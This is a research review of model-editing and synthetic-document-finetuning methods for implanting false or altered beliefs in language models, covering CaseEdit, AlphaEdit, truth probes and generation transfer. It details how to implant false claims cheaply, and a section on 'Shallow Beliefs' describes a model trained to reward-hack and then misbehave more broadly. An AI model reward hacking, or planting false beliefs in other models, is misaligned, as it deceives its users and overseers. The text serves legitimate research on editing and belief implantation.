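The mildest edits of this kind replace a typical answer with one that is unusual but possible. Reddy and Kuo's CaseEdit dataset contains 900 such edits, all about household objects. The objects and their ordinary uses, properties and locations come from the later version of ATOMIC. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the rest in three steps.

It first proposed an unusual place in the home for each object, such as a garage toolbox for the butter knife. It then wrote a new use, property or location to suit that place, in this case "tightening flatheads". Finally, it wrote four questions for each edit, or 3,600 in total:

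| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Reliability | What do I use my butter knife for? |
| Generalization | What can I use to tighten a screw? |
| Locality | What is a chef's knife used for? |
| Portability | I lost my butter knife, what can I use instead? |

Each question has five options: the old answer, the new answer and three unrelated ones. Reddy and Kuo did not have people check the edits on a large scale, and some are rather odd. In one, a pillow put in the freezer becomes "cold and soothing".

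They edited 50 randomly chosen objects in Llama 3.2 3B, one after another, and then asked the questions about all 50.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| MEMIT | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ROME | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| MEND | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

AlphaEdit has the best scores, but 50 edits provide only 50 questions for each measure. Its lead over MEMIT is about one and a half questions for reliability and half a question for locality. The table leaves out MEMIT_CSK because Reddy and Kuo ran it on a different model, GPT-2 XL, so its scores can't be compared with these.

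The locality scores are hard to interpret. A chef's knife isn't meant for "spreading" or "tightening flatheads", so the options as Reddy and Kuo describe them may not include a right answer. Reddy and Kuo also list the unedited model at 0.00 on all four measures, although it cannot have suffered side effects from editing.

The probabilities behind the choices look much less impressive than the scores. Reddy and Kuo report the average probability of the new answer before any edit, right after its own edit, and after further edits to other objects:

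| Method | Before | After 1 edit | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With five options, chance is a probability of 0.20 for each. An answer at 0.29 can still rank first if the other four have about 0.18 each, so these probabilities are consistent with the reliability scores. But a model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would pick the new use less than a third of the time. After 100 edits, MEMIT's new answers are barely above chance. MEMIT is slightly ahead after the first edit, and AlphaEdit's advantage appears only as edits accumulate.

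### Can shared weights mean "in this house"?

CaseEdit is meant to capture what is true in one home, but its sample questions never mention the home or the toolbox, and only the word "my" hints at either. The edited model therefore learns something closer to "butter knives are for tightening screws" than to "in this house, the butter knife doubles as a screwdriver". The test also counts "spreading" as a wrong answer, although the family presumably still uses the knife for that.

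Locate-then-edit methods make this hard to avoid. They apply the change at the last token of "butter knife" and optimize it to hold in any context. If a prompt mentions the house first, attention can carry that information to "knife" and alter the key there. But the keys with and without the house are probably very similar, so an exact edit to one would change the output for the other almost as much. An editing method could try to preserve the output for the plain "butter knife" key while changing it for the other, but CaseEdit does not test this.

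A simpler solution is to give each household its own copy of the model, which fits Reddy and Kuo's plan of running small models on devices in the home. The edit then needs no condition, because everyone who uses the model lives in the house. The model would still answer wrongly when someone asked about butter knives in general, for example to help a child with homework.

Shared weights can store a claim that applies only under a certain condition if the training includes that condition. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about many false claims and put each claim in a special tag before its documents. They tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest rate, training made the model more likely to accept a claim when it was in the tag, but not when the tag was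 missing. At the two higher rates, the model also started to believe the claims without the tag. The name of a household could presumably serve as a condition too, although a note in the prompt would be much easier for a fact about a single butter knife.

### Three ways to implant a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried much harder cases. They implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them into four grades by how strongly each one conflicts with what the model already knows:

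| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Event within the training data | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The egregious group includes the claim closest to everyday common sense, that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). It also includes the claims that honeybees can break the sound barrier and that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. The grades therefore don't measure possibility, since anyone can put a cake in a very hot oven, while arithmetic that varies by location is closer to inconceivable.

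For each claim, the researchers started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including reasons for the claim and some of its consequences. In the cake version, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. The researchers then compared three ways of getting this information into the model.

The first was prompting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation, and the researchers used the most effective one.

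The second was AlphaEdit, which can only swap one short answer for another. The researchers split the description into single sentences and had a language model rewrite each as a swap. One swap replaced 350°F with 450°F after the words "The optimal temperature for cake baking is".

The third was synthetic document finetuning (SDF). A language model listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generated specific ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost around $80 per claim. Documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and agreed with the description. Making them look realistic mattered much less.

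The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict each token $x_t$ from the ones before it, as in its original training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \mathbb{P}[\,x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\,].$$

A recipe, a news article and a textbook chapter that all take 450°F for granted push the weights toward the same claim from different contexts. The training left the original weights $W$ fixed and learned a small addition to them,

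$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only 64 columns and $A$ only 64 rows. This common technique is called LoRA.

Each synthetic document also began with a short marker that the model did not have to predict, so the model could learn to bring up cakes unprompted after the marker rather than everywhere. When the researchers left out both the marker and the web pages, the models sometimes mentioned their implanted claim in answers to largely unrelated questions.

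### Does the model use the claim?

A model that has merely memorised "450°F" could repeat it when asked about cakes and ignore it the rest of the time. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether the claim affected other answers, in three kinds of task:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Practical task | Write the code for a smart oven |
| Consequence | What heat safety rules does a commercial bakery need? |
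| Rough estimate | How much do bakeries spend on maintaining equipment? |

The last question depends on the claim because hotter ovens might wear out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers discarded responses it found ambiguous.

Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, except that neither reliably got models to act on egregious claims in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. For example, one invented theory was that traders unconsciously favour prices in line with the Fibonacci numbers. When asked whether finance students should study psychology, the SDF model recommended it and cited the invented research, while the AlphaEdit model listed arguments on both sides and never mentioned the theory.

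High scores on claims about the most recent events mean less than they seem to. In these claims, a surprising real event usually did not happen, and the unedited model often already rated that version more plausible than the truth.

### Does it defend the claim?

Prompting and SDF gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, or had Claude argue against the claim for four turns.

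The prompted models often gave up their claims. On the Kansas vote, for example, the prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit both went back to the true result, while the SDF model insisted that the amendment had passed. In debates, SDF models often tried to persuade Claude. SDF models were much less consistent on egregious claims. The one trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

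Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and allowed it up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case, its reasoning compared both baking temperatures and described 350°F as common advice, but it still chose 450°F. Across the claims, the model changed its position during its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

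*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the concern that models edited with SDF might only be pretending to believe what they were taught. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. The model gave the false answer to plain questions but dropped it much more readily than the SDF models when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. It also stuck to the subtle claims and the older events less often than the SDF models did in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. This is fairly good evidence that SDF does more than make a model pretend, at least for plausible claims.

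Outside evidence can still change an SDF model's answer. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the real facts, the implanted beliefs weakened considerably. But unedited models moved about as much toward the false account when the search returned that instead. Search results seem to strongly influence both kinds of model, so the weakening does not suggest that the implanted beliefs are especially shallow.

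### Truth probes

The researchers also looked for signs of belief in the hidden states. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on the hidden states of statements that are known to be true or false. It estimates the probability that a new statement with hidden state $h$ is true as

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{true}] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^T h + b)}},$$

where training sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. This can work because models represent truth roughly as a single direction, a finding that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarises along with evidence that pushing the hidden states in this direction makes answers more truthful.

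Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on 200 statements that put something in the right or wrong category, for example by calling a Colombian airline a company or an artist. They then applied it to the implanted claims. A method succeeded if the probe labeled the false claim true and the corresponding real fact false. Both prompting and SDF usually succeeded, except on the most egregious claims.

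The prompted models passed this test even though they abandoned their claims under pressure. A positive probe result is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief. It may reflect what the model treats as true in the current conversation.

In a stricter test, researchers looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 true claims the model already knew for comparison. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. When the claims were implanted with SDF, the probes identified most of the false ones but missed all five about the most recent events and three of the five about older events.

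Even if a probe can detect an implanted claim, the model does not necessarily disbelieve it. Some of the features the probe used responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something seemed. The synthetic documents also contained many more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have learned to recognise their style. The implanted true claims came from the same kind of pipeline, which partly controls for this, but there is less reason to describe a true claim as surprising.

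### Why the weight edits did not generalize

The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method is designed for facts such as the capital of France. Here it had to convey a whole story in fragments, such as that a 2022 Kansas amendment passed "by a surprisingly narrow margin", which is much longer and vaguer than the name of a capital city. A short fragment such as "the amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment. A longer one adds words before the edited token, so the key represents those words along with the subject. Slocum and colleagues tried many versions and found no good compromise.

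They also tried writing many more swaps for each sentence, which did not consistently help. This makes it less likely that AlphaEdit failed because it had too few swaps. But the extra swaps might have interfered with each other. Earlier work on MEMIT showed that several edits to the same subject in one batch can conflict, and a description of cake baking probably yields many edits about cake.

The implementation may also have put the method at a disadvantage. Slocum and colleagues describe changing the first weight matrix of one MLP layer, whereas MEMIT changes the second matrix in several layers. If their description is accurate, they tested a different version of the method from the one used in the earlier experiments.

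A more basic reason is that the methods optimise different things. AlphaEdit makes one short answer more likely after one subject, which doesn't require the model to connect baking temperature with oven code or safety rules. SDF trains the model to predict whole documents in which the claim appears in many contexts.

An experiment that kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts generated them supports this explanation. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but much worse on consequences and estimates. Finetuning on narrow data can therefore have as limited an effect as a weight edit.

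The size of the weight change seems to matter less. When the researchers reduced the inner dimension of $BA$ from 64 to 1, SDF became much weaker, but training for ten passes instead of one restored strong beliefs. At dimension 1, LoRA makes a rank-one update to each matrix it adapts, the same form as a ROME edit, although LoRA usually adapts many matrices. This suggests that a small change to the weights can implant a broad belief if the training is broad enough.

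A fairer comparison would give both methods one simple claim, such as that butter knives are for tightening screws, and use the same test questions. Slocum and colleagues did not test a claim this simple, so their results are strong evidence against using AlphaEdit for complicated stories but weaker evidence about edits to a single everyday judgment.

### Success depends on what the model already finds plausible

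Slocum and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which false claims an edited model would accept. They asked the unedited model to rate each claim from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true), but these ratings were poor predictors. A better predictor was the probability the unedited model gave to the false claim when choosing between it and the real fact. With SDF, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most tests, though the estimate is rough because it comes from only 24 claims.

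Less plausible claims also needed more training. Belief in a claim typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but belief in the egregious claims kept rising up to 40,000. The egregious claims also needed varied documents. For example, one was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment in their code. When the researchers trained on 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 once, belief in this claim on direct questions fell from 80% to 50%.

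Warnings followed a similar pattern. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked, the model could recognise that the documents were false, yet it still learned from them. Conflict with existing knowledge therefore seems to be what protects a model, and a warning helps only where this conflict is already strong.

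*Did you lie?* (2026) similarly argues that prompting may not get a model to fully adopt a claim it finds implausible.

Across open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted claims stayed level or rose with model size. The models all dated from 2025 or earlier, and a model trained to question its own knowledge might behave differently.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept claims from a tag in the prompt, so it doesn't have to be retrained for each claim. After training on 10,000 false claims, Qwen3-8B acted on new ones without attributing them to the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. But it abandoned claims when challenged more often than models trained with ordinary SDF. It was weakest under such challenges on claims about events after its training data ends and on egregious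 claims, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

They also found that, as a side effect, ordinary SDF on a single false claim made a model considerably worse at telling real things from fictional ones, while the model with the tag kept most of this ability. They measured this by asking models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real or fictional, then subtracting the average probability of "real" for the fictional things from the average for the real ones, so a perfect score is 1. Scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed in either case, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the damage.

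Models can also fail to use implanted claims. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that models often recalled a claim when asked directly but ignored it during tasks. Writing documents closer to the task helped. So did dropping the marker and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages, both of which Slocum and colleagues had used to stop models from mentioning the claim too often. An editor may therefore have to choose between a claim that the model uses too little and one that it mentions too often. The training also caused one model, gpt-oss-120b, to end 2% to 10% of its responses in gibberish.

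*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the idea of deep belief. Jose and Stastny used SDF to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking is acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem, for example by making a program exit before the test can check it. The model passed belief tests similar to those of Slocum and colleagues, including adversarial prompts and debates.

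Jose and Stastny then trained the model on programming problems with flawed tests, so that it learned to cheat. Ordinary models that learn this tend to start misbehaving in unrelated situations too, perhaps because they associate cheating with being bad. The SDF model misbehaved more than models without SDF, with an average misalignment score between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. It should have avoided this if it had really come to see reward hacking as acceptable. Ordinary models did not start to misbehave elsewhere when an instruction in the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable.

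SDF did work as intended when the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but does not easily override an existing one, even when the model's answers suggest that the override worked.

The distinction comes from work on values and later training, not facts about objects, so it may not carry over to everyday knowledge. If it does, teaching a model that a butter knife can also tighten screws should be easier than teaching it that butter knives are not for spreading. CaseEdit requires both at once, because it counts the ordinary use as a wrong answer.

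## Do edits to plausibility judgments carry over into open generation?

No one has tested whether editing a model's plausibility judgments also changes what it writes. Gupta and colleagues used their editor, MEMIT_CSK, to change a model's True/False labels, but they didn't look at the edited model's writing. DEM, the editor for free-text answers, changed what a model writes, but its results don't include labels. The closest evidence comes from edits to facts, where a change in one format usually carried over only partly to another. A corrected label is therefore weak evidence that the model will write differently.

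### What the two commonsense editors measured

Gupta and colleagues scored their edits only by comparing the probabilities of True and False, because a prompt like "People eat" has several good endings. That is a good reason not to judge an edit by a single completion, but they could have compared the probabilities of particular endings, such as "oil" and "fire" after "Soil absorbs", before and after each edit. They mention other commonsense tasks only as future work.

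CKEBench, the benchmark in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, could have supplied part of the missing comparison. A table caption in the paper lists three formats: directly generated answers, multiple-choice questions and true/false questions. However, the table shows only prompts with written answers, and the main results cover only generated text. The paper's discussion reports a 13.8-point gain for DEM on "the true/false questions dataset", but the same figure appears in the results for generated text, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. If the true/false items exist, running them on the edited models would have taken little extra work and would have shown whether edits that change a model's written answers also change its true/false judgments.

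### Why a new label may leave the writing unchanged

The probability of a statement and its label together breaks down into three parts:

$$\log P(\text{soil absorbs}) + \log P(\text{oil} \mid \text{soil absorbs}) + \log P(\text{True} \mid \text{soil absorbs oil}).$$

MEMIT_CSK's search raises only the probability of the target judgment after a complete statement such as "Soil absorbs oil". It doesn't reward changes to the probability of "oil" after "Soil absorbs", which determines how often the model writes that completion.

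The edit could still affect the middle part indirectly, depending on which token the editor changes, because the model has to choose the word "oil" before reading it.

| Edited token | How the edit could affect the choice of "oil" |
|---|---|
| "Soil" | Attention carries the changed state forward to "absorbs" |
| "absorbs" | The model predicts the next word from the changed state itself |
| "oil" | Only through overlap between the keys at "oil" and "absorbs" |

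An edit at the object can't influence the choice of that object, except by accident, because the model has already chosen it by then. The edit could still affect the rest of a story after the word "oil" appears. Object edits corrected the most labels on 20Q, but they may be among the worst edits for continuations where the model has to choose the object.

A verb edit is better placed, but its effect is hard to predict. The search can return any change at "absorbs" that later makes the model answer True. That change also alters the next-word prediction, and it might raise the probability of "oil", lower it or leave it unchanged.

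MEMIT's search also includes a penalty for changing the model's predictions after a neutral prompt, which discourages changes in free text. In GPT-2 Large, Gupta and colleagues raised the weight of this penalty sixteenfold, from 0.0625 to 1, and the share of corrected labels hardly changed (90.79% and 92.11%). The editor can apparently change labels while holding at least some other predictions in place, although the researchers do not report how far those predictions moved.

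Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the general version of this argument in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. An edit request specifies what the model should output for certain prompts. Many sets of weights meet the request equally well, and they can give opposite answers to any other prompt. Which set the editor finds depends on things like the starting weights, the choice of layers and the search settings.

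Most locate-then-edit methods use a learning rate of 0.5 in their search, and Ye and colleagues found that this produces hidden states far larger than the model's usual ones. A rate of 0.01 brought the states back to a normal size and reduced unwanted effects on other questions. Gupta and colleagues' best settings for GPT-2 XL used rates of about 0.02 to 0.13, but those for GPT-2 Large went up to 0.79. Two edits with the same label score could therefore behave quite differently in free text.

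### Why it might change the writing after all

Edits to plausibility judgments might carry over into open generation if a model uses the same internal estimate of plausibility to label statements and to choose words. Larger models represent plausibility along a few directions in their hidden states, and preliminary evidence suggests that pushing the states along these directions changes the output. An edit that moved "Soil absorbs oil" in the plausible direction might therefore change both the model's label for the statement and the text it generates.

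A shared estimate would not guarantee that edits carry over, because the search accepts any change that makes True more likely, including one that bypasses the estimate and acts directly on the label. Such a change may have been easy to find in Gupta and colleagues' models, which they had just trained to give these labels. The estimate would also have to be available at "absorbs", before the model has read the object.

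There are at least three possible outcomes, and they predict different things:

| What the edit changes | "oil" after "Soil absorbs" | "fire" after "Soil absorbs" |
|---|---|---|
| The shared estimate for soil and oil | More likely | Still unlikely |
| Only the label | About the same | About the same |
| A link between "absorbs" and True | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

The label is True in all three cases, so a label test can't distinguish them. The PROBE SET results look most like the last row, because labels changed about as often for statements with an unrelated new word as for those with a synonym.

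Even if an edit to plausibility judgments carried over completely into generation, the change in any one answer's probability could look small. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) explains why by distinguishing two uses of the same model. A model used as a validator judges whether an answer is correct and can accept every correct answer with full confidence, while a model used as a generator has to divide its probability among the correct answers. The paper calls a model consistent if the validator accepts exactly the answers the model believes to be valid and the generator gives probability only to those answers.

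One simple way to write a consistent generator is

$$p(y) = \frac{w_y v_y}{\sum_{y'} w_{y'} v_{y'}},$$

where $v_y$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and $w_y$ is how readily the model would mention it. Suppose that the weights for things soil absorbs are 80 for water, 15 for moisture and 5 for oil. While the model rejects oil, it writes "water" 84% of the time and "moisture" 16%. A perfect correction changes this to 80%, 15% and 5% for oil. (The numbers are invented.) Ten sampled continuations would then contain no "oil" at all about 60% of the time. A tester should therefore compare probabilities instead of waiting for the word to turn up.

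### Do unedited models write what they endorse?

Ordinary models often write answers that they would reject, and accept answers that they would be unlikely to write. *RankAlign* (2025) measures this gap by correlating, across many candidate answers, the log-odds that the model would produce each answer with the log-odds that it would judge the answer correct. Training based on ranking the candidates narrowed the gap by 31.8% on average. This worked better than the reverse approach of training the model to write answers that match its judgments. The result is weak evidence against trying to change a model's writing through its judgments.

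The two scores can differ even if the same estimate of plausibility contributes to both, because what a model writes also depends on how common a word is and how the prompt leads up to it.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) studies the same gap for facts. A model fails as a generator if it names London as the capital of France. It fails as a verifier if it rejects the statement that Paris is the capital or accepts the statement that London is. The paper also distinguishes verifying facts a user might look up from verifying the model's own answers. MEMIT_CSK's tests use only statements supplied by other people or models. An edited model might accept "Soil absorbs oil" from a tester, then write a story in which the oil stays on the surface and accept its own statement too.

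On difficult questions, the gap between judging answers and producing them seems to grow as models improve. *UQ* (2025) found that models' ability to validate candidate answers to such questions grew faster than their ability to produce them. The trend became noisier when the researchers added two more models, and the models that answered better were not always better at judging. Checking an answer to a hard question is often easier than finding one, which could explain much of this result. Naming something that soil absorbs takes little searching, so the gap for everyday statements may be smaller and have other causes.

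### How far factual edits survive free writing

Even when an editor aims directly at a written answer, much of its apparent success can disappear once the model writes freely. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues made single edits to Llama 3 8B and tested them on 3,000 questions while changing one part of the test at a time. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

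| Test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, with the correct earlier tokens supplied | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own output | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The last change does the most damage. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating his name. Another gave the expected date for April Fools' Day, 1 April, but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". A True/False test would miss such errors because it scores only one token.

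Edits with short answers hold up better. Both methods still scored about 88% under the realistic test on CounterFact, a standard set of false factual edits with mostly short answers. An edit that directly targeted "oil" after "Soil absorbs" might therefore do reasonably well. The problem with a label edit is that it targets a different word in a different place.

*ScEdit* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical test by asking edited models how to do something, so that they have to use the new fact in a series of steps. It covers both false facts and facts that have changed over time, and scores individual tokens as well as whole texts. All the methods did worse on these questions than on the usual tests. ROME did well on the token scores, but its full texts left clear room for improvement. The equivalent for a plausibility edit would be to correct "Soil absorbs oil" and then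 ask how to clean up an oil spill in a garden.

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) also found a large gap in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words. Their best method produced the new answer to the edited prompt at least 97.6% of the time on two standard benchmarks. They also tested it with free answers to 2,272 questions that the models had got completely wrong before editing. After editing, only 17.6% of LLaDA-8B's answers and 23.8% of Dream-7B's were fully correct, falling to 12.6% and 20.2% when the researchers reworded the questions. The benchmarks used different facts, so the drop can't all be attributed to free writing.

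### Answers and verdicts can change separately

The closest test of transfer between writing and labels is the True/False test that Liu and colleagues gave their edited models, although it runs in the opposite direction, from answers to verdicts. These are the results for MEMIT on all four datasets, as percentages:

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B: new answer | Judged true | Qwen2.5 7B: new answer | Judged true |
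|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 64.6 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| ZsRE | 95.4 | 64.4 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 13.6 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 14.9 |

The researchers excluded statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, so the verdict scores mostly count flipped verdicts. Some transfer clearly happened, but the share of statements that showed it ranged from about one in seven to nearly two thirds.

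Liu and colleagues do not report how often the edited models called other false statements true, so a model that called every statement true after editing would get a high verdict score. This might explain the gap between generation and verdict scores for EMMET, a relative of MEMIT. On MQuAKE, Qwen2.5 edited with EMMET produced the new answer in only 38.2% of cases but judged 74.1% of the new statements true.

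Transfer from labels to open generation is probably harder. When a model labels "Soil absorbs oil", it has already read the whole statement and can use anything an earlier edit changed about it. When it chooses the next word after "Soil absorbs", it has neither the full statement nor a label to draw on.

A result from Guo and colleagues comes closer to a verdict changing on its own. They edited statements in one direction and tested them in reverse. For example, they might edit a model to say that the capital of France is Rome, then ask it which country has Rome as its capital. They also had the models judge the reversed facts.

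| | Reverse answers, before and after | Reverse judgments, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 22.4 → 22.5 | 30.6 → 38.9 |
| Dream-7B | 20.3 → 20.1 | 18.2 → 32.1 |

The judgments improved by 8 and 14 points, but the answers did not improve. When the researchers also installed the reverse direction and used their full method, scores for reverse answers rose to 63.2% and 83.6%. The experiment used diffusion models, and the original edit was to a statement rather than a label, but it shows that judgments can improve without improving answers, and that an editing method may have to target the kind of output it is meant to change.

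Negated prompts can show whether an edit that carries over into generation has the right meaning. If a model has learned that someone's mother tongue is English instead of French, "French" should be more probable than "English" after "Her mother tongue is not". Even on Wiki-CounterFact, where MEMIT-edited Llama 3 rarely completed a negated prompt with the new answer, it still gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 80.3% of cases.

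Ye and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked about a different property of the edited subject. After MEMIT edits, the new answer beat the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. A plausibility edit could similarly make the model answer True to both "Soil absorbs oil" and "Soil does not absorb oil". Gupta and colleagues did not test negated statements.

### What happens when the model reasons first

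Current models often write out reasoning before they answer, and two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether this helps an edit. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) edited models to reverse the documented positions of American public figures on political issues. They used 2,178 positions held by 261 people and made one edit at a time.

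After ROME edits, Llama 3.1 8B chose the reversed position in 94.5% of multiple-choice questions. When it was told to analyze the evidence first, the rate fell to 33.0%. For Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 86.0% to 46.4%. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, because the analysis also had to support the reversed position.

In one free answer, Mistral stated the edited claim that a politician supports an absolute right to own guns, then described her work on banning assault weapons. The edit had changed the opening sentence but not the knowledge the model used to write the rest.

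Cao and colleagues found a partial remedy. They asked the edited model for evidence supporting its new position, added this invented evidence to the target text, and repeated the edit. Llama's score with analysis rose from 33.0% to 73.1%, but its ordinary multiple-choice score fell from 94.5% to 81.0%. Someone editing plausibility judgments could try a similar method, using a label followed by a reason as the target, such as "True, because soil is porous".

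Ye and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They installed false facts in chat models and asked ordinary questions that required the edited fact and one other. A language model scored how well each answer agreed with the edit, and they rescaled the scores to 0 to 100. ROME raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 6.4 to 65.8. After editing, most answers got either full marks (56.7%) or zero (24.2%). With MEMIT, scores rose with the model's general ability, from 47 for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to about 61 for Qwen3.5-9B.

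In about 81% of the correct answers that the researchers classified for ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, the model first wrote out the edited fact and then took the second step. This suggests that the two studies may differ because reasoning helps when the model writes out the edited fact and builds on it, but hurts when the model starts from other knowledge that contradicts the edit, such as a politician's speeches and votes.

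Edits to plausibility judgments might or might not carry over into open generation. Gupta and colleagues' verb edits on PEP3k did not improve the model's score on statements of reasons, such as that soil is porous. A good model's other knowledge should support an edit that corrects a mistake, so reasoning might help the correction carry over, but the same knowledge will work against an edit that installs something false.

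An edit could also carry over through reasoning, even if judgment and generation don't rely on a shared estimate of plausibility. While planning a story, a model might work through whether soil can absorb oil, produce the edited answer, and write the scene accordingly. GPT-2 doesn't plan this way, but a current reasoning model might at least some of the time.

### The one positive sign for everyday text

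ConKE is the only work of this kind whose edits seem to have improved what models wrote about everyday events in general. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct such writing by editing weights.

ConKE edits completions rather than plausibility labels. Its results show that edits aimed at everyday text can improve everyday text, but they leave open whether editing labels would do the same. Comparing the two kinds of edit can show how much improvement a label edit misses.

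### A test with one set of edits

An experiment could settle the question by making one set of label edits and testing the edited model in several formats. It should use a recent open-weight model that can already label everyday statements, so that it needs no fine-tuning for the task. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict the next token on labeled statements, half of them implausible. If this training covered the statements as well as the labels, it also taught the model to write implausible statements such as "Tree kicks ball".

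The edits should come from PEP3k, where human voters rarely disagreed, and should correct the model's actual mistakes in both directions. If a strong model makes too few mistakes, the researchers could also reverse some correct labels, but they should report these edits separately because the model's other knowledge would conflict with them. Separate copies of the model would receive edits at the subject, the verb and the object. Another copy would receive completion edits that directly target "oil" after "Soil absorbs", and a control copy would receive the same number of label edits about unrelated things.

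Every copy would then take the same four tests:

| Test | Prompt | Desired result after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Is "Soil absorbs oil" true or false? | True |
| Continuation | Soil absorbs | "oil" gains on "fire" |
| Story | Write about someone who spills oil in a garden | The oil soaks in |
| Negation | Is "Soil does not absorb oil" true or false? | False |

For the continuation test, let $P$ be the probabilities before the edit and $P'$ those after it. The transfer is

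$$T = \log\frac{P'(\text{oil} \mid \text{soil absorbs})}{P'(\text{fire} \mid \text{soil absorbs})} - \log\frac{P(\text{oil} \mid \text{soil absorbs})}{P(\text{fire} \mid \text{soil absorbs})}.$$

If "oil" rises from 1% to 3% and "fire" stays at 0.1%, $T$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Comparing the two words cancels out changes that affect every object equally. $T$ should be negative for a statement that the edit marks as false. The average $T$ for label edits divided by the average for completion edits would measure how much of the possible change in the model's writing the label edits achieved.

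The stories need more care because a story can leave the question unanswered. The prompt should make the plot depend on the edited judgment without stating it, and the model should decide when to stop. Raters who don't know which copy of the model wrote a story would record whether the oil soaks in, stays on the surface or isn't mentioned again. The model should also judge the key sentence of its own story, to show whether its writing and its judgments agree.

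If the oil soaks into the soil in 40% of the control copy's stories, a good chance of detecting a rise to 50% would require about 390 stories from each copy. The stories should cover many different edits, since hundreds of stories about soil would test only one. Running them with and without a reasoning step would also be useful. A change that appears only with reasoning would suggest that the model is looking up its edited verdict, while a change in both would be better evidence that its judgments and stories rely on a shared estimate.
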